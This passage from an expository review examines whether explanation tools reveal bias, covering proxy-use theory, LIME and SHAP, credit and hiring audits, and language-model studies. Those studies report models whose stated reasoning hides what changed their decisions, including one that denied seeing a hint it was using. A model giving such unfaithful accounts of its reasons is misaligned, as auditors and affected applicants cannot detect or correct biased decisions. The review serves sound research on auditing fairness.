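The city used the same reweighted model in the pilot, so an explanation of its formula would have been the same before and after the bias reversed. The differences were in the applicants and the investigators' judgements. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low. More than half the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, since the 1,600 applications produced few wrongful flags in each group. The city also ran the analysis itself, because of data protection law, and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

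The case is also a problem for testing, because the reweighted model had looked fair in tests on past applications. The city did find the original model's bias in a trial that affected nobody, so Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, went a little too far when she told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. But the trial did not predict what would happen in the pilot, and neither published account reports that anyone foresaw it by reading the model.

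### The case for looking inside

The tests on Smart Check could show which groups it wrongly flagged, but not why. It might have combined its inputs into a rough guess at nationality, or used facts about assets and addresses that happened to differ between the groups. Datta and colleagues argue that the cause matters because it is part of legal arguments about discrimination, bears on whether a business necessity excuses unequal results, and suggests how to repair the model.

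One example is a bank that decides on home loans in a city with two mostly white and two mostly black postcodes. If the bank lends only in the white postcodes, it is using postcode as a stand-in for race. If it lends in one white postcode and one black one, perhaps because both are suburban, its rule has nothing to do with race, even though the bank could have worked out an applicant's race from the same data.

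A dishonest bank might also hide discrimination by offering loans to people who were unlikely to accept them. Suppose half the applicants of each race are keen to borrow, and the bank makes offers to keen applicants from the white postcodes and reluctant ones from the black postcodes. Half of each group gets an offer, so the offer rates are equal even though the bank's rule depends on the racial make-up of the postcode.

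This example shows that a simple comparison can miss proxy use, and that reading the code would reveal which comparison to make. It does not prove that the code is necessary, because a tester who compared only keen applicants would find that the bank made offers to all the white applicants and none of the black ones.

#### Defining proxy use

Datta and colleagues define proxy use in terms of a model's program. Split the program into an intermediate calculation and the remainder, which takes the result of that calculation as an input. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute Z if some such split meets two conditions:

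- The intermediate result is a proxy for Z. In the strict version, each can be computed exactly from the other.
- The intermediate result influences the decision. For at least one set of values of the other inputs, changing it changes the output.

Under this definition, a proxy is therefore a calculation inside the model, which may combine several inputs or use only part of one. The bank that lends in one white and one black postcode does not count as using a proxy for race, because the definition requires prediction to work in both directions. An applicant's postcode predicts their race, but their race does not predict whether they live in one of the two chosen postcodes.

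Perfect proxies are rare, so a looser version has two thresholds. The strength of the proxy is

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where X is the intermediate result, H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 when X and Z are independent. The influence is the probability that the decision changes when the intermediate result for one randomly chosen person replaces that for another. A program has proxy use if some intermediate result reaches both thresholds.

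Even when a model is known to use a proxy, people must judge whether that use is wrong. Joblessness, for example, was associated with gender in a set of Japanese credit applications, but a lender might justify using it on the grounds that it is relevant to repayment.

#### The impossibility result

It would be convenient to define proxy use by a model's behaviour alone, without reference to how someone wrote the program. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four requirements at once:

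- Explicit use: if changing Z itself can change the output, the model has proxy use of Z.
- Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use of Z, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value for people in the population.
- Dummy: adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs are statistically independent of Z, the model does not have proxy use of Z.

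*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by Datta and colleagues, gives the proof, which needs only three yes-or-no variables. In a lending example, let Z be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of A, with half the applicants in each. Let X be 1 for people born in the second half of the year, which is true of half of each group. Let Y be a code on file that is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

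1. A model approves an applicant when exactly one of Y and Z is 1. Changing Z alone changes the decision, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of group membership.
2. Add X as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy requirement, nothing changes.
3. Replace Y with its calculation from X and Z. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use.
4. Z now appears twice and cancels out, so the model approves exactly those people for whom X is 1. By the dummy requirement, Z can go.
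5. The model that remains approves everyone born in the second half of the year, and it still counts as having proxy use of group membership. But date of birth is independent of group here, so by independence it does not.

The contradiction depends on accepting all four requirements. Anyone who cares only about results has good reason to reject one, because the first and last models make the same decision about every possible applicant. But the first model uses each person's group and the last does not, which matters to someone who cares what the lender did. Comparing the models' decisions on real applicants could never reveal this difference. The theorem rules out only a general definition, and does not show that behaviour is inconclusive in every case, or even in most.

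Under the program-based definition, two programs that compute the same function can receive different verdicts, and Datta and colleagues concede that a determined adversary could evade it by rewriting the code. Their search also misses some cases of redundant encoding in which many weak proxies, scattered through a program, add up to a strong influence. They tested the method on small models such as decision trees and think it would need new techniques to handle models as large as deep neural networks. The method also requires data on the protected attribute.

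The method requires access to the program's code. Software measures each expression's association with the protected attribute and its influence on the decision, then reports the expressions above the thresholds. A person has to understand only those expressions, not the whole program. For the models it covers, the search provably finds every case that meets the definition. However, association and influence are estimated from a sample, and the definition leaves out some kinds of indirect discrimination.

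Datta and colleagues also applied the method to the promotion exams behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters in New Haven. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, but its branches for captains and lieutenants had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Passing the lieutenant's exam perfectly predicted that a candidate did not belong to a minority. They write that they could not have identified this without looking into the model. That seems too strong, because the data recorded which rank each candidate applied for, and comparing results by rank would have shown the same thing.

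### Which senses of bias a perfect explanation settles

A perfect explanation fully settles only direct disparate treatment, because it shows whether group membership affects any score. The other senses all depend on facts outside the model:

| Sense of bias | Does a perfect explanation settle it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use of group membership | Yes | Nothing |
| Use of a proxy | In part | Data linking the inputs to group membership, and a judgement of whether the use is justified |
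| Disparate impact or unequal selection rates | No | Decisions by group |
| Unequal error rates or poor calibration | No | Decisions or scores, with outcomes, by group |
| Predictions that are systematically wrong | No | Outcomes |
| Bias in the target | No | A separate measure of what the target stands for |

In the rows marked "No", an explanation can still suggest what to investigate. For instance, it could reveal that the lender's software treats a missing income as zero. For proxies, an explanation can go further and show that a model relies on relationship status or postcode. But showing that a lender chose postcode to exclude group B requires evidence about the lender, such as e-mails or records of the alternatives it rejected.

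## Do explanation tools reveal bias in practice?

A complete description of a model with hundreds of inputs would be too long to read, so every explanation tool leaves something out, and different tools leave out different things. Researchers have used credit models, X-rays, court records and online comments to test whether the tools can still reveal bias.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known tools, both produce feature attributions.

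LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one decision by fitting a simple model around it. Suppose the lender's model has refused an applicant. LIME then works as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the applicant's record and randomly changes some inputs in each copy.
2. It runs the lender's model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
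4. It fits a linear score to the results, using only a few of the inputs.

The weights in that linear score are the explanation. In the notation of Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here L measures how badly g matches the lender's model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the applicant. Ω measures how complicated g is, and including it keeps the explanation short.

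SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the average score of all applicants, reveals this applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, give the formula for input j as

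φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and j) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the expected score when we know only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

To calculate v(S), SHAP needs values for the inputs it has not yet revealed. One version draws them from all applicants, while another draws them only from applicants who match this one on the inputs already revealed. The two versions can give different answers when inputs correlate.

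Suppose the lender's model receives an applicant's postcode and group but ignores the group. It gives everyone in the south of the city a score of 0.8 and everyone in the north 0.4. Applicants are split evenly between groups A and B, and 10 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B live in the north. The average score is therefore 0.6. A group B applicant in the north scores 0.4.

| Method | Postcode | Group |
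|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.40 | 0 |
| SHAP, filling in from all applicants | −0.20 | 0 |
| SHAP, filling in from matching applicants | −0.12 | −0.08 |

LIME gives the full effect of moving from south to north, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average. The last row averages the effects of revealing the postcode and group in each order. Revealing the postcode first lowers the expected score from 0.60 to 0.40, and revealing the group then changes nothing. Revealing the group first lowers the score to 0.44, because most of group B live in the north, and revealing the postcode then lowers it by the remaining 0.04. The postcode's average share of the drop is therefore 0.12, and the group's is 0.08.

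An auditor looking for disparate treatment would clear this lender based on the first two rows but might accuse it based on the third. Both SHAP calculations are correct. The version that fills in values from all applicants shows what the formula uses, while the version that fills them in from matching applicants shows what each fact about a person reveals about their score. The second version could help an auditor look for proxies, but only if the auditor knows which version produced the numbers.

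Tools for explaining language models also give conflicting results. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes how attribution methods tend to credit different words for the same prediction by the same model. Some systematically favour certain positions in a text, or punctuation marks such as commas and full stops.

### What an attribution leaves open

Even when everyone agrees on which version of SHAP to use, an auditor may not be able to learn what they want to know from an attribution. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone. An applicant who earns £30,000 gets a score of 0.5, and the average is 0.6. SHAP attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, and income is the only input, so its attribution is −0.1. It would be the same whether a rise to £32,000 would increase the applicant's score, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

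Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties that SHAP has. The shares must add up to the difference from the average, and if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share must depend only on its own effect. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in an input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is with neural networks, then in the worst case

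specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The attribution does no better than a coin toss. The theorem holds because the attribution also depends on how the model treats people very different from this applicant. Someone could produce any attribution by changing the model's scores for those people, without changing its scores for the applicant or similar people.

A worst case may be rare among models that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images, and nobody could have known beforehand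 where they would work.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of changing a model's inputs and rerunning it many times. For ten inputs and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of real responses without any false alarms. That many runs would take little compute for a loan model, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together.

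Retraining a model can also change its explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a credit model with two strongly correlated inputs, income and the debt-to-income ratio. If a lender trains it twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers that start the training, SHAP might rank income first in one version and the debt ratio first in the other. The three researchers proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to every version, stable across versions and free of ties. If two equally good versions rank the inputs in opposite orders, a single ranking without ties must be wrong about one version. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

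They conclude that using SHAP to audit a model for proxies can amount to tossing a coin. This goes too far for a model already in use, because the two versions may really use income differently, and two auditors who examine the same version should get the same ranking. The theorem does show that an audit of one version may not hold for the next, which matters to a lender that retrains its model every few months.

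It is also unclear how unequal two inputs must be before the problem goes away. With the same correlation of 0.9 and the same small difference in the inputs' true effects, the ranking flipped 48 per cent of the time in one of their experiments and never in another. Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report near-equal inputs as tied. This gives a stable result, but it describes the average of those models rather than the single model the lender uses.

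### Explanations that misstate the gap between groups

In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019) made an early proposal to measure bias directly from attributions. They suggested testing for demographic parity by checking whether the average size of race's SHAP values was close to zero. They had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a model to imitate its ratings. Race had an average SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled race at random among the defendants.

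This test can miss bias or report it wrongly. The lender that scored people on income and postcode could pass despite the gap between its groups, and the college that adds points to correct its entrance test could fail even with equal admission rates. Using an imitation of the original model adds another problem, because an imitation that receives race as an input can learn to use race even if the original never did.

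LIME can also miss an explicit double standard. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a model approves members of the majority if they score above 5 on one measure, but requires more than 6 from the minority, who make up 27 per cent of the population. LIME's explanation gave a single threshold for everyone, close to 5. Anyone who relied on it would think the model would approve a minority applicant who scored 5.5, but it would reject them.

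A linear rule could have described this model exactly by adding one point for members of the majority. The failure therefore probably comes from how LIME simplifies, as Dai and colleagues suspect, and a better tool might avoid it. They added a term to LIME's formula that penalizes an explanation when its gap between groups differs from the model's, and report promising results on the COMPAS data. But calculating the penalty requires the model's decisions for each group, and anyone who has those can measure the gap without an explanation.

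An explanation can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the predictions of the simple model behind an explanation matched those of the complex model it was meant to explain. They used data on incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, and compared groups by sex or race.

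The largest difference was for LIME and a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average for all students. For the intensive-care data, the gap was less than one point. SHAP showed no difference when it used every input, because its shares then add up to the model's exact score. Differences appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation readable. The worst-served group was not always the minority. Training the explanations to do better on hard cases or smaller groups reduced some differences but did not eliminate them.

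Rudin objected that nobody knows where an imperfect explanation is wrong. These results show that the errors may also fall mostly on one group, so that the explanation misstates the bias. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the error in the gap between groups equals the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, while the simple model used to explain its decisions approves 82 and 70 per cent. The explanation then shows a gap of 12 points instead of 20, even though it is off by only a few points on average.

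A dishonest developer can also make the explanations of a discriminatory model look innocent, as several studies that Popoola and Sheppard review have demonstrated.

Popoola and Sheppard make the strongest recent case against relying on these tools. They argue that explanations computed after training are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model is procedurally fair, meaning that it judges people by the same criteria whatever their group. A model would be unfair in this way if it penalised an applicant from one group more heavily than an applicant from another for the same debts, even if both got a loan. Whether group membership changes a model's reasoning is a causal question, and answering it from observed data requires assumptions about what causes what.

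That seems right for a model's full causal history, because no record of applicants shows what a person's income or address would have been if they had belonged to another group. However, an auditor who can run the model can change an applicant's entry for group membership, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. This settles whether the model uses group membership directly when it scores that applicant. Their standard is also open to dispute, because it would fail the college with the corrected entrance test.

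### Biases that the user does not suspect

A main argument for explanations is that they can reveal biases nobody thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting flaws in image models. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category, so that the model learned to rely on that feature to identify the category. One model estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, another graded arthritis in knees and a third identified breeds of dog. They counted a model as flawed if adding the feature to other images made it misclassify more than 85 per cent of them.

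They tested three types of explanation: attributions that highlight parts of an image, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. If the user knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, the attributions highlighted it. On the bone-age X-rays, their similarity to the ideal explanation was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But they also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed a flaw that the user did not know about, and the blurred background was hard to detect even for users who knew about it.

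*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

The results may not fully apply to lending or hiring. Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unaware user as someone who sees only images without the planted feature, such as X-rays without the added tag. A loan model has the same inputs for every applicant, so someone reviewing its attributions would at least see the word "postcode". The experiment is more like a case where bias is spread across many inputs, because no single input would alert the reviewer, just as nothing in an untagged X-ray would alert the user to the tag.

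### Where explanations have helped

The best evidence in the tools' favour comes from consumer credit. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) summarises a study that the American nonprofit ran with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. Its funders included Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth and JPMorgan Chase. The researchers built four models for approving credit cards. The simplest was a logistic regression, a traditional scoring method, with more than forty inputs, and the most complex was a neural network with several hundred. They tried tools from seven vendors and several open-source ones.

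Nobody knew the true explanation of the complex models, so the researchers tested each tool by changing the inputs it had named as important and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. With the best tools, changing the named inputs moved predictions further than changing random inputs or inputs closely correlated with the named ones. With the worst, predictions sometimes moved in an unexpected direction, and changing other inputs had more effect. Similar tests showed that some tools could identify inputs with a relatively large effect on the disparities between groups.

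No tool was best at every task, and SHAP did well in some vendors' versions and badly in others. The better tools agreed with one another more often, especially once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. The tools could not directly identify interactions between inputs, which a complex model might use as a proxy for race.

These results are compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which means that a lender cannot trust an attribution just because SHAP produced it. FinRegLab's researchers trusted a tool only after changing the inputs and checking the model's response, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues propose.

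FinRegLab also examined what lenders can do once they know which inputs drive a disparity. The traditional approach, dropping or adjusting those inputs, made the models in the study less accurate and did little or nothing for fairness. Automated searches produced a range of models with much smaller disparities and less loss of accuracy. One kind of search trains a model both to be accurate and to keep disparities small, and another uses a second model to detect disparities and correct the first as it learns. FinRegLab concludes that the most powerful methods for managing fairness did not necessarily depend on first explaining how the model worked.

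Redundant encoding is a likely reason, since these models had many other inputs to make up for the dropped ones. FinRegLab suggests that the automated searches succeed because they take more of the inputs into account. But the searches need actual or estimated data on applicants' groups, and some lenders worry that using such data to train a model could count as disparate treatment.

More recent work finds that explanations are better for flagging biased individual decisions than for judging whole models. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect hate speech. They replaced the words for one group in a comment with words for another, for example "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They checked whether 16 attribution variants gave more weight to the group words in comments where the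 change was large. The best variants did so consistently, across several models and for race, gender and religion. But the explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

Swapping the words is a paired test, which compares two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership. Wang and colleagues used it to judge whether the explanations were right, so anyone able to run it would already have the answer the explanations were meant to give. One of their best methods, occlusion, removes a word and runs the model again, which is almost a paired test. Explanations may be more useful where no natural swap exists. The variants that were most faithful to the model were not necessarily the best at detecting bias.

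Whether an attribution flags the right decisions also depends on how people use it. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a model on census data to predict high incomes and treated a prediction of high income as progress to the next stage of hiring. To test whether the share of total attribution falling on sex, race and age could identify biased decisions, Barach checked which decisions changed when those inputs were reset to the values of the advantaged group. When a changed decision was paired with an unchanged one, the changed decision had the higher share only 26.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

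The share of attribution given to sex fails because it ignores how close a candidate is to the threshold. Sex may account for most of the attribution for someone far below the threshold who would still be rejected as a man, while a tiny effect can decide a borderline case. Barach's own method, which uses the change in score after the reset, got 96.3 per cent of such pairs right, but this is weak evidence of its quality because the same reset determined which decisions counted as changed.

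### Do people recognise bias in an explanation?

An accurate explanation helps to find bias only if someone recognises the bias in it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge a simple model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. It was trained on the data from the COMPAS dispute, with race as an input. Half the participants saw a second version, trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment lowered the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

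Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions, two of which would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. They saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of each input;
- the percentage of people with each characteristic who had reoffended;
- the outcomes of similar past cases;
- the changes that would have reversed the prediction.

On average, participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Explanations of individual cases made the unfair predictions stand out more than general descriptions of the model did. Counterfactuals did this most clearly, such as the statement that a defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white.

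But the counterfactuals lowered fairness ratings of the original model only among people who already thought it wrong to use race. About a third of participants considered using race fair or had no view, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. General descriptions also made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair. Two reviewers could therefore read the same accurate explanation and disagree about whether it showed a bias.

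This was also an easy test. Race appeared by name, so nobody had to recognise a proxy. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that depended on race, but the test data contained only 23 such cases and 992 others. A reviewer who opened six cases at random would have had about a 13 per cent chance of seeing any that depended on race. Every participant saw an explanation of some kind, so the study cannot show how much worse people would have done without one.

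Adebayo and colleagues did include a comparison without explanations. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among those who did not know that the model might rely on a shortcut, the median rating of a flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

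Telling people about possible shortcuts helped less than one might expect. They still gave a flawed model a median rating of 3 when shown attributions or influential training images. The rating fell to 2 only with the method based on named concepts, which can't test for concepts that nobody has thought of.

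## Can a language model's stated reasons or internal workings show whether it is biased?

A loan model has a fixed list of inputs, so an attribution can at least cover them all. Large language models, which employers now use to screen CVs, read free text, and anything from a first name to a turn of phrase might affect what they recommend. But a language model can also write out reasons for its recommendations, and researchers with access to its internals can study the computation that produces them. Either the stated reasons or the computation might show whether the model is biased.

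### Do the stated reasons mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, experimenters change one detail in the prompt and run the model again. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentioned that detail. They do this for many prompts because a model can answer the same prompt differently by chance.

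The best-known early result comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and co-authors added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark suggesting a particular answer. The cues influenced the models' answers, and according to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models rationalised those answers without acknowledging the influence.

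Another of their tests concerned social stereotypes. The researchers gave models an ambiguous story about two people from different groups, with weak evidence about each, and asked which of them had done something. They then swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer, but models sometimes chose the person who fitted the stereotype both times, and their reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the stereotype.

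Reasoning models are better at acknowledging planted hints, but how much better is unclear. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Chen and co-authors (2025) found that such models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a much higher figure for 12 newer models, whose reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 answers that hints had influenced. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures also depend on the scoring method, as they come from a single language model acting as judge, and a different automated procedure put the average at 82.6 per cent.

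Another problem is that the person who receives the answer may not see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of them, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint about a third of the time. Worse, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while evidently using one.

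*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, in contrast, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That could be true if the hint only led the model to an argument that it then followed. But if the reasoning leaves out race, an auditor can't use it to tell whether race affected the decision, even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

### A hiring test with realistic details

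Hiring decisions are much closer than artificial hints to what an auditor cares about. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told eight language models to decide whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used 111 real CVs and changed the names and pronouns so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or a White candidate, or from a man or a woman. The commercial models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet. The other four, Mistral Small 24B and three of Google's Gemma models, were open, so anyone can download them and examine their internals. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

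In the simplest setting, which copied earlier studies, the instructions seemed to work. Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points on average across the four instructions, and 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

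Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but it was about as large after they deleted those passages. All these models are well behind today's best, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current ones. The finding that a model can pass a simple test but fail when the prompt is more realistic is more likely to last.

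Where the commercial models showed a significant bias, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any stated justification that mentioned race or sex. Karvonen and Marks also tested Claude 4 Sonnet as a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity, but its reasoning never mentioned that identity.

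One of these CVs described about 20 years of IT work in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model concluded that the candidate's core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it concluded that a government background without experience at a modern technology company might not put the candidate in the top tier, and recommended rejection. In both cases, the model praised the candidate's leadership and technical experience and criticised the CV's format. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who had not read the other.

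Karvonen and Marks suggest that how accurately a model's stated reasons reflect its actual reasoning depends on the task. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, so those steps have to contain much of the actual reasoning. But it can reach a hiring decision without writing any steps and then supply plausible reasons. If this is right, stated reasons are least reliable for judgements like hiring, where people most often worry about bias.

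### Searching for biases that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks chose race and sex in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice as well. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
2. For each feature, a language model rewrites applications in two versions, one that brings the feature out and one that removes it.
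3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. Software compares how many applications succeed only with the feature and how many succeed only without it.
5. Another language model reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If the reasoning cites the feature in more than 30 per cent of them, the procedure drops it, because the aim is to find influences that the reasoning leaves out.

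Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models and to decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. When they changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion in one loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and refused the other. In its reasoning, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in one case and was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, although the ratio was the same. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion.

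The search again found biases in favour of women and minority candidates, as well as some biases that earlier researchers had not listed. Three models were 2.1 to 4.8 points more likely to approve a loan if the application showed good English, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. In hiring, one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether a given influence is unfair.

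These results weaken the claim that only an explanation can reveal a bias nobody thought of, because the search found several such biases without any account of how the models worked. But the search tests only the features that the first language model proposes, and that model might never have proposed lacrosse, which vetting uncovered in one real hiring tool. The search also misses some biases involving features it does test. It detected 34 of the 40 biases that the researchers secretly instructed a model to apply, one at a time.

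A model can also be biased even if its reasoning discusses race openly. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models' reasoning did, sometimes only to dismiss them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The procedure counts a dismissal as a mention and drops the feature, even if the decisions depend on it. A human reader might believe the dismissal, which would be a worse mistake.

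Some studies find that models favour women, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found higher salary estimates for men. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. The versions also differed in wording, for instance "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used the same words for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter. Yet those changes rarely made a significant difference to how warm or assertive the candidate seemed in the written recommendation, so someone comparing the recommendations would have had little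 reason to suspect a difference in the salary estimates.

Asking a model to give reasons does not reliably make it fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs in a Singaporean setting, where the models could still infer ethnicity from languages and sex from hobbies. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and may have increased it for some models.

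Written reasoning may become even less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason for Anthropic to inspect its models' internal workings.

### Removing race and sex from inside a model

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, represents each token in its context. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a single score. If the score is usually high in texts about White people and low in texts about Black people, the direction encodes race.

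Karvonen and Marks found such directions in the four open models and neutralised them. At each layer, their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that differ in the race of the person described, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number in the result by how much that activation usually varies, and scale the whole list to length 1. The result is the direction u.
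3. Calculate b, the midpoint between the two groups' average readings on u.
4. Whenever the model reads a CV, replace each token's list of activations v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the token's reading on the direction. Suppose texts about White people have an average reading of 3 and texts about Black people an average of 1, so the midpoint, b, is 2. If a token in a CV has a reading of 2.8, the formula subtracts 0.8 times u, which brings the reading to 2. Every other token also ends up at 2, so this reading no longer distinguishes the groups. The researchers did the same for sex. They chose the midpoint because setting the readings to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

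The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. The directions came from invented scenarios, yet they worked on real CVs. They also worked when the CVs contained no names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. This suggests the models were inferring race from the college, since a direction derived from names would probably not have closed the gap if they were responding only to something else a college can signal, such as prestige.

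The edit had side effects, which the table shows for the realistic setting. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.

| Model | Interview rate before the edit | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
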